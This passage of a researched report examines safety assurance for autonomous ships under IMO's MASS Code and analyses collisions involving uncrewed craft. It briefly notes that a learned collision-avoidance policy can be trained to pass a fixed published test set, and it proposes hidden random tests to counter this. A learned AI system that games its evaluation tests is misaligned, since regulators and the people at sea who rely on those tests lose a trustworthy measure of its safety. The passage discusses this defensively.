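At final approval, the developer submits a summary that justifies the ship's equivalence to a conventional one and links each piece of evidence to the test plan. The summary is close to an assurance case, although the approval annex does not use the term.

One example of a safety claim is that *within its operational envelope, own ship gives way in every crossing where the COLREGs require it to*. In this example, own ship is a large cargo ship with a learned policy and Krasowski and Althoff's filter, and its envelope is the open sea with one other power-driven ship nearby. The claim holds only if these five statements are all true.

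| Statement | Evidence so far | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| The formula expresses the duty to give way | Its numbers reflect knowledge of the open sea | The flag state's agreement that a turn five minutes before the collision is early enough |
| The software recognises every crossing | A proof that no two encounter types overlap | A proof that no crossing falls between types, and the rate at which real sensors miss or misplace ships |
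| The policy can choose only compliant manoeuvres | A proof, and no violations in 600 simulated encounters | What the policy may do if every manoeuvre fails the check |
| The ship carries out the chosen turn | Simulations in which the ship moves exactly as the model predicts | Full-scale turning trials, with and without cargo and in a current |
| The ship uses the policy only within the envelope | A written list of limits | Tests in which a second ship or a fast boat appears and the fallback has to respond |

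The third statement, the only one about the learned policy, has by far the best support. Most of the missing evidence concerns the sensors, the hull and the wording of the rule, and a conventional planner would need nearly all of it too.

A strong result for one statement cannot make up for a weak result for another. The 600 encounters without a failure put the filter's failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, provided the measurements are perfect. If the tracker misclassifies 2% of crossings and own ship fails to complete another 0.5% of its turns, own ship could fail to give way in up to 3% of crossings, even if the first and last statements hold. In that case, engineers would gain more from improving the tracker than from running another thousand simulations of the filter.

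Without the filter, the case would fail at the third statement, because Müller and colleagues' retrained policies still broke the rule in about 10% of the random encounters where it applied. The developer would have to replace "in every crossing" with a measured rate, and the flag state would have to decide whether that rate was acceptable.

The developer writes the assurance case and has an interest in its success, so a reviewer should also look for evidence against each statement. In this example, none of the favourable evidence reveals the gap between "head-on" and "crossing". The case also applies to only one version of the software, so after any retraining the developer would have to repeat the tests that involve the policy and explain why the other evidence still holds.

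### Goals or fixed tests

A regulator could avoid much of this argument by requiring every ship to pass the same set of encounters. A fixed test is cheap to repeat after an update, gives the same result in every flag state and lets owners compare products. It also requires less technical expertise from the regulator. Delegates told the committee that many developing countries lack the expertise to oversee these ships, yet under a goal-based code their officials may have to judge whether the evidence about a neural network is good enough.

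Standards can also become unequal when each flag state interprets the goals separately. The developer agrees the evaluation criteria with the flag state, and shipowners can choose their flag. If one government accepts a turn five minutes before a collision and another requires 12 minutes, owners have a reason to register with the first. Ships from the two flags would then meet at sea with different thresholds for when to act. The code limits this problem a little, because a certificate lapses when a ship changes flag and the new government must be fully satisfied before issuing another.

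A serious weakness of fixed tests is that a developer can train a learned policy to pass them. A fixed set also cannot fit every ship. A slow-turning tanker and a small USV need different time limits, and open-sea encounters do not test a ship for work in a narrow strait. Under goal-based requirements, the developer must show that the evidence suits the ship and its waters.

The two approaches work better together. A flag state could keep the goals and add two sets of test encounters. The first would be published, and every ship would have to pass it, which would catch basic faults. The second, larger set would be drawn at random from traffic in the intended area and not shown to the developer beforehand, so that it could be used to estimate the failure rate. The regulator would still have to set a pass mark, which depends on what the ship's safety is meant to match.

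### Equivalent to a conventional ship

In a press release on the day the MASS Code was adopted, IMO (2026) described its safety standard as "equivalent" to that for conventional ships. The code refers instead to the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", a wording that can lead to a different pass mark.

One possible standard is the safety that conventional ships achieve. Accident records do not give these ships' collision rate per encounter, so a developer cannot plan a test against that standard. To show with 95% confidence that the software is no worse, the developer would need about 300,000 encounters without a collision if conventional ships collide once in 100,000 encounters, but about three million if they collide once in a million.

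Another reading is the safety that the rules require of a competent crew. The word "expected" fits this reading better, since Apache and Polesie were conventional ships and neither behaved as the rules require. Under this standard, a developer could not excuse a late turn by showing that human officers are often late too. But the standard is stricter than anything human crews must prove before they sail, and it could keep a ship out of service that would have reduced collisions.

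Equivalence also depends on whose safety counts. Suppose 100 collisions between conventional ships and small boats kill 100 people on the boats and 10 on the ships. If uncrewed ships had 105 such collisions in the same traffic, 105 people would die, all of them on the boats. Total deaths would fall from 110 to 105, but the risk to people on the boats would rise by 5%. A flag state that looked only at the total would approve the change, though people on the boats would have good reason to object.

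The code is unclear on this. Its general provision on risk assessment names people on board, the environment and the safety of the autonomous ship, but not people on other vessels. Other provisions, including those on fallback and collision avoidance, do protect other ships. Friedman observes that the draft dealt mostly with risks to the ship's own systems and less with the risks those systems cause. A careful flag state would require separate risk figures for people on board and for others.

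Autonomous and conventional ships can also have the same average failure rate but fail in different ways. Human officers make different mistakes on different ships. If 100 ships run the same policy and it fails in one kind of crossing, all 100 will fail in that crossing until someone updates the software. The owner would need a way to warn or restrict the whole fleet after the first failure, and owners of conventional ships have no comparable need.

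### The timetable to a mandatory code

IMO plans to work on a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 through a new chapter of SOLAS. Several delegations called this schedule unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The committee acknowledged in its report that the 2032 date is ambitious and that the 2030 target may need to be reconsidered. DNV therefore describes 2032 as the earliest date for entry into force.

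In the meantime, IMO intends to run an experience-building phase, collecting evidence from ships that use the voluntary code. The committee agreed in May to set up the phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how. The next attempt will be at the committee's meeting on 14–18 December 2026 (dates from IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). The draft instructions for the working group include a reporting template, with the data fields needed for later analysis, and a specification for a shared data repository.

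Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and South Korea has proposed a three-stage process modelled on earlier work on ballast water. The industry association One Sea wants strict deadlines. Other delegations want to keep the reporting burden low and put the quality of the rules ahead of meeting the 2030 target. According to DNV, IMO can adopt the mandatory code even if the phase is not complete.

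Whether the phase can help assess equivalence will depend largely on the choice of data fields. Reports of accidents and completed voyages alone would not be enough to estimate how reliably a ship gives way. Analysts also need the number of encounters in which it had to give way, the time and size of each turn, every human takeover and the software version in use. They would need the same figures for conventional ships in the same waters, which shore radar and AIS could partly supply.

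## Collisions and failures involving uncrewed vessels

IMO wants to collect experience from large autonomous ships, but little has accumulated so far. Investigators have examined several collisions involving much smaller uncrewed craft, most under five metres long. None of these craft would come under the MASS Code.

### A rowing scull in Baltimore

On 7 August 2024, a 16-foot (4.9 m) autonomous vessel called VICAR 602 hit a 27-foot rowing scull on the Patapsco River in Baltimore and cut it in half. The rower had jumped into the water moments earlier. The US Coast Guard closed its investigation in March 2026.

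VICAR 602 was undergoing a 72-hour test while people observed from a crewed boat nearby. According to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*, the test required the anti-collision system to be off because the observation boat was inside the system's detection area. The system would presumably have kept reacting to the boat. With the system off, only the observers could keep VICAR 602 clear of other traffic. The plan called for three people on watch, but there were only two, and both were distracted.

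If each observer independently overlooked one boat in ten, a team of three would miss one boat in 1,000 and a team of two would miss one in 100. Losing one of three observers would therefore make a miss ten times as likely. These estimates are optimistic, because one event can distract all the observers at once.

The testers had other options. They could have programmed the system to ignore the observation boat, but the sensors might then have merged a scull passing close to that boat with it, and the software would have ignored both. They could have kept the observation boat outside the detection area, but it is harder to judge from further away whether a scull will pass 10 m or 50 m ahead. Closing that stretch of river to other boats would have avoided both problems, but it would have inconvenienced the rowing club.

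The system might not have prevented the collision even if it had been on. A scull is narrow, sits very low in the water and reflects little radar. The maker said the system could comply with Rules 13 to 17, but supplied no standard to support this. Without one, the claim has no definite meaning, because the same turn can pass one published scoring scheme and fail another.

Complying with Rules 13 to 17 might not have been enough anyway. The head-on and crossing rules apply only between two power-driven vessels, and the ranking in Rule 18 does not mention boats under oars. The US Inland Rules, which apply on the Patapsco, are the same in this respect. Unless one craft was overtaking the other, VICAR 602's duty to the scull came from the general rules on lookout, safe speed, early action and good seamanship, none of which the maker's claim covered. A developer who tests only encounters between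 power-driven vessels would not notice this gap.

VICAR 602 also had no marking to show that it was uncrewed. Other boaters might keep further away from a marked vessel, but a marking might not have helped this sculler, because scullers sit facing the stern and see little of what lies ahead.

### The research craft on Lake Erie

Three days later, a motorboat ran over an uncrewed research craft on Lake Erie, about six miles from Monroe, Michigan. The craft belonged to NOAA, the US agency for oceans and weather. In its first notice of the accident, NOAA (2024) said the Coast Guard was asking about the craft's lighting and collision-avoidance system. In October 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported that the craft could not avoid a collision by itself.

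The craft was a SeaTrac SP-48, 4.8 m long, with only about 30 cm of its hull above the water. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the craft was in a mode called "adapted hold", in which software steered it back to preset waypoints whenever it drifted beyond a radius of 150 feet (46 m). The software corrected for wind and current but did not account for traffic. The NTSB concluded that the craft "could not calculate decisions regarding navigation or operational action".

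A pilot on shore was supposed to make those decisions. He was working from home, and the craft's navigation cameras were off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026). The 45-foot motorboat hit the craft at about 20 knots and heeled so sharply that its operator fell to the deck. The operator had minor injuries, and his boat suffered about $100,000 of damage. The research craft, worth about $186,000, was a total loss.

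The motorboat's operator had six decades of experience and never saw the craft. The waves were about three feet high, three times the height of the visible hull. An observer with eyes 4 m above the water could not see the hull in a trough more than about 60 m away if there were a wave crest 10 m in front of it. At 20 knots, a boat covers 60 m in six seconds. The operator could have glimpsed the hull from further away when a wave lifted it, but he would have had to recognise a low object that kept disappearing.

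Electronic detection also failed, partly because of choices on the motorboat. The Maritime Executive reports that AIS would have revealed the craft's position, but the motorboat had no AIS, radar or chart plotter in use. Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, adds that the motorboat's radar mast was folded down. The Maritime Executive calls this fully compliant for a boat of that size, which is true of the equipment it must carry. But Rule 5 also requires a lookout by all available means appropriate in the circumstances, so it may have required the motorboat to run the radar it already had. Radar might not have helped, because the NTSB thought the craft's fibreglass hull would return little signal.

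The craft could not sound a warning either. Rule 33 does not require vessels under 12 m to carry a standard whistle, but they still need some means of making an efficient sound signal.

The NTSB concluded that poor visibility and inadequate monitoring left the craft without a proper lookout. This conclusion holds even on a functional reading of Rule 5, which might accept cameras instead of a person on board, but not cameras that are switched off. Swanson also mentions a study in which a Coast Guard officer takes the stricter view that uncrewed vessels do not comply with the requirement for a proper watch.

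Active monitoring could have prevented the collision. If the cameras had been on and had shown the motorboat at 500 m, a pilot watching the screen would have had about 49 seconds before impact. In the Trondheim ferry experiment, most people watching a single vessel took over within 20 seconds even without a warning. That would have left almost half a minute to move the craft, which at 1.5 m/s takes about seven seconds to travel 10 m sideways. But a pilot who looked at the screen once every few minutes would probably have missed the whole approach.

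The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the Coast Guard to set national standards for the visibility and collision avoidance of uncrewed craft, and to put them into federal regulations. It asked NOAA to make sure other boaters can detect NOAA's craft, to test this, and to match remote monitoring to each craft's actual autonomy, mode and location. It asked SeaTrac to make the SP-48 easier to see. Swanson reports that the Coast Guard began drafting policies on uncrewed vessels in 2020 and 2021 but had not published them when the NTSB released its report.

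### Two uncrewed boats off California

In July 2025, an uncrewed boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. Reuters, which obtained video of the incident, reported that officials were trying to fix a software fault when another uncrewed boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. In an earlier test, an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A person familiar with the tests told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failings and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software.

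That account is anonymous and second-hand, but the type of failure is familiar. One program chooses the boat's manoeuvres and another controls the engine. If messages between them stop, the engine program needs a rule for what to do next. If it keeps the last throttle setting for two seconds and then cuts the power, a boat moving at 10 m/s travels 20 m before the cut and then drifts. Without such a limit, the boat continues under power. Neither outcome depends on how well the first program chooses manoeuvres, or on whether it is a neural network.

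The stalled boat also shows the weakness of stopping as a fallback, because it lay in the path of a second boat that did not avoid it. It is unclear whether the second boat failed to detect the stalled one, detected it but chose the wrong action, or never received a command to turn.

The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* describes the accidents as part of a series of setbacks that led Pentagon leaders to question the Navy office responsible for uncrewed vessels. The office's head was removed in May, so the July collision cannot have been the reason.

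### Iceni Legend and X18

The British case is the least understood. On 19 September 2025, at 12:13, the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend collided with the uncrewed survey vessel X18 in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, off the east coast of England. Iceni Legend, 22.4 m long, was taking personnel to a turbine with six people aboard. X18, 4.58 m long, was surveying underwater. Nobody was hurt. Iceni Legend returned to port taking on water through its damaged bow. X18 sank, and nobody has recovered the wreck.

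These facts come from MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), published that September because the full report would not be ready within a year of the accident. By then, MAIB had finished investigating and was preparing a draft for a 30-day consultation. The interim report gives no causes. MAIB has considered the conditions on the day, visibility and communication between the two vessels, and the regulation of uncrewed vessels, but has not yet explained how X18 was being controlled.

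Iceni Legend's port bow hit X18's starboard side, which suggests how the vessels met but does not establish which had to give way. If this was an ordinary crossing with Iceni Legend approaching from starboard, X18 was the give-way vessel. But if Iceni Legend came from far enough behind, it was overtaking and had to keep clear. A vessel that is surveying may also count as restricted in its ability to manoeuvre, which would reverse the duties in a crossing. Either vessel may also have turned just before impact.

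Poor visibility is not an obvious explanation either. The skies were clear, the swell was half a metre and the wind was about 10 knots. At that date, time and latitude, the sun was about 39 degrees above the horizon, close to its highest point of the day, although MAIB lists it as low in the sky. Glare off the water could still have hidden a small hull, but less easily than if the sun had been near the horizon.

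Iceni Legend's top speed is 32 knots (16.5 m/s), according to Riviera's *UK government starts investigating CTV autonomous vessel collision* (2025). At that speed it would cover about 500 m in 30 seconds. Its speed at the time of the collision is not public, but fast crew boats are normal traffic around wind farms, and they violate a premise of Krasowski and Althoff's proof.

### A confidential report

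CHIRP, a British programme that publishes anonymised safety reports from seafarers, has commented on an incident that left an uncrewed vessel disabled. It asks whether the owners accepted a higher risk of an incident because nobody was aboard. It warns that rescuers approaching a damaged craft may face moving parts, live electrical systems and unpredictable movements. It adds that IMO has confirmed that state-funded rescue services need not recover uncrewed vessels. An owner without a recovery plan may therefore leave the vessel adrift as a hazard to other ships.

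CHIRP's question also applies to the other cases. In Baltimore, on Lake Erie and at Greater Gabbard, everyone in danger was on the other vessel. An owner who considered only the cost of losing the uncrewed craft would have ignored the risk to those people.

The report is anonymous, so no one outside CHIRP can tell whether it describes an accident that is already public. Adding it to a list of known accidents could count the same event twice. The report is useful for identifying hazards but not for estimating how often they occur.

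### Whether learned collision avoidance was at fault

These accidents would show that learned collision avoidance is unsafe only if an investigator found that a learned policy was in control, had a reasonable picture of the traffic and chose a bad manoeuvre. The table shows how far each case falls short of these conditions.

| Case | What failed | Was a learned component involved? |
|---|---|---|
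| Baltimore, 2024 | Test planning and supervision | Not in the avoidance decision, because the system was off |
| Lake Erie, 2024 | Sensing and supervision; the craft had no decision function for traffic | Not in the avoidance decision |
| California, 2025 | Communication between programs, according to one anonymous source | Not established |
| Greater Gabbard, 2025 | Not established | Not established |
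| CHIRP report | Possibly planning, if the owners accepted too much risk | Not established |

No case meets the standard, and in two of them learned avoidance could not have chosen the manoeuvre. This does not show that learned avoidance is safe, because a function that was off could not fail, and learned policies have steered few vessels in ordinary traffic so far. The evidence against such policies comes from experiments, such as the rule violations that Müller and colleagues measured.

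The Baltimore incident exposes a problem for any assurance case built on an action filter. Krasowski and Althoff's proof applies only while the filter is running. If testers or operators can switch it off, the assurance case also needs evidence about who may do so, what must replace the filter, and how the ship or its operators will detect that it is off. For example, when collision avoidance is disabled, the software could block departure until three named observers confirm that they are on watch. This check would have revealed that the third observer was missing, though it would not keep observers attentive.

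Human error contributed to both accidents, but people made these mistakes while compensating for things the machines could not do. In Baltimore, two attentive observers might well have stopped VICAR 602 in time, but the testers had turned off a system that could not operate alongside its own observation boat. On Lake Erie, somebody left the cameras off, but the SP-48 relied entirely on its pilot to avoid collisions, and other boaters could hardly see or hear it.

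The NTSB made two recommendations to the regulator, three to the organisation that ran the craft and one to the manufacturer. It called for changes in design, testing and procedures that would still be needed if NOAA replaced the pilot with a more careful one.

The term "human error" also obscures the role of design. People are bad at monitoring a craft that nearly always behaves correctly, especially over 72 hours or from home. If a developer relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes, that person is part of the safety system, and a predictable lapse in their attention is a design fault as well as a personal one.

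The two claims also imply different remedies. A regulator that blamed learned software would restrict neural networks, which would have changed nothing in Baltimore or on Lake Erie. Blaming individuals would lead to retraining, which would not have made the SP-48's hull visible. A requirement that every uncrewed craft always have a working lookout, whether a person or a proven system, would have applied in both cases.

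### Why the accident rate is unknown

There is too little public data to tell whether uncrewed vessels collide more often than crewed ones. Calculating a collision rate requires the number of collisions and a measure of exposure, meaning how much opportunity there was to collide. For uncrewed vessels, a few collisions are known, but almost no exposure figures are public.

Nobody has published how many encounters uncrewed vessels have had, so their collision rate cannot be compared with that of crewed vessels. Suppose crewed vessels collide once in 100,000 encounters and uncrewed vessels have had two collisions. The uncrewed rate would be ten times higher if those collisions occurred over 20,000 encounters, but ten times lower if they occurred over two million.

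Fleet size is a poor basis for estimating a collision rate. Riviera reports that X18 was one of 31 uncrewed vessels run by the survey company XOcean. If each worked 200 days a year, the fleet would have 6,200 vessel-days a year. One collision in that time would give a rate of one per 6,200 vessel-days, but with a single event the 95% confidence interval runs from about one per 1,100 vessel-days to one per 245,000. Choosing this fleet because it had a collision also biases the estimate upwards, since similar fleets without one do not make the news.

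A longer period without accidents would not necessarily show that uncrewed vessels are safe either. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) reports that the Coast Guard evaluated six 33-foot uncrewed Saildrone vessels on the Great Lakes from April to November 2026. That is at most about 1,300 vessel-days. Even if none of the six collided, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate would be about 0.8 per vessel per year, which is far too high to be reassuring.

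These vessels also differ from the SP-48 in ways that should affect their risk. In a release before the evaluation, the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) described them as highly visible, monitored by people around the clock, and equipped with radar, cameras and "collision-avoidance artificial intelligence". Combining their vessel-days with the SP-48's would give an average that represents the risk of neither. It is also unclear from the term "artificial intelligence" whether a neural network chooses the manoeuvres or only recognises boats in camera images, so the vessel-days cannot simply be counted as operation under learned policies.

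The unit used to measure collision rates can also change which vessel appears safer. A craft that holds its position travels so little that a single collision gives it a very high rate per mile, but its rate per day may be much lower than that of a ferry that crosses a busy harbour 40 times a day. Collisions per encounter is a better measure, but it requires a definition of when an encounter begins. A vessel in a crowded wind farm will record many more encounters if the threshold is a predicted passing distance of half a nautical mile than if it is 100 m.

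The accident counts for crewed vessels are larger but have the same gap. MAIB received reports of 1,631 accidents in 2024, up from 1,592 in 2023, according to Pinsent Masons' *MAIB report flags concerns over ‘human watchkeepers’ in maritime industry*. These figures include all kinds of accidents, not only collisions. The increase of about 2% could reflect more traffic, more complete reporting or chance.

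Severity categories do not make the accident records of crewed and uncrewed vessels comparable. MAIB classes the Greater Gabbard collision as a "very serious marine casualty", although nobody was hurt, because the loss of a vessel is enough for that category. The sinking of a 4.58 m survey craft is therefore in the same category as the sinking of Verity, in which five people died. Owners are also more willing to risk an uncrewed craft, and small craft are easier to destroy, so comparing serious casualties would probably make uncrewed vessels look worse than comparing deaths would.

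Attributing a collision to crewed or uncrewed vessels can also be difficult. Iceni Legend had a crew and X18 did not, so their collision belongs in the records of both groups. Dividing collisions by fault would avoid the double counting, but MAIB investigates to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame, and it has not yet published the causes of this collision.

Near misses are more common than collisions and could supply more data, but crewed and uncrewed vessels record them differently. An uncrewed vessel can log every close pass automatically, while a crew has to decide that a pass is worth reporting. If each group had 100 close passes, the software might record all 100 and the crews only five, making the uncrewed vessels appear 20 times more dangerous. Near misses can also go unrecorded when an uncrewed vessel cannot detect what passes it. With its cameras off, the SP-48 could have had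 many near misses before the collision without its pilot knowing of any.

Shore radar could count close passes in the same way for both groups, but a fair comparison would also need a record of each uncrewed vessel's mode. If a fleet had one collision in 10,000 hours with avoidance on and one in 1,000 hours with it off, its overall rate would be one per 5,500 hours, but the rate with avoidance off would be ten times the rate with it on. Radar could measure how close VICAR 602 came to other boats, but only the operator's log would show that its avoidance system was off.
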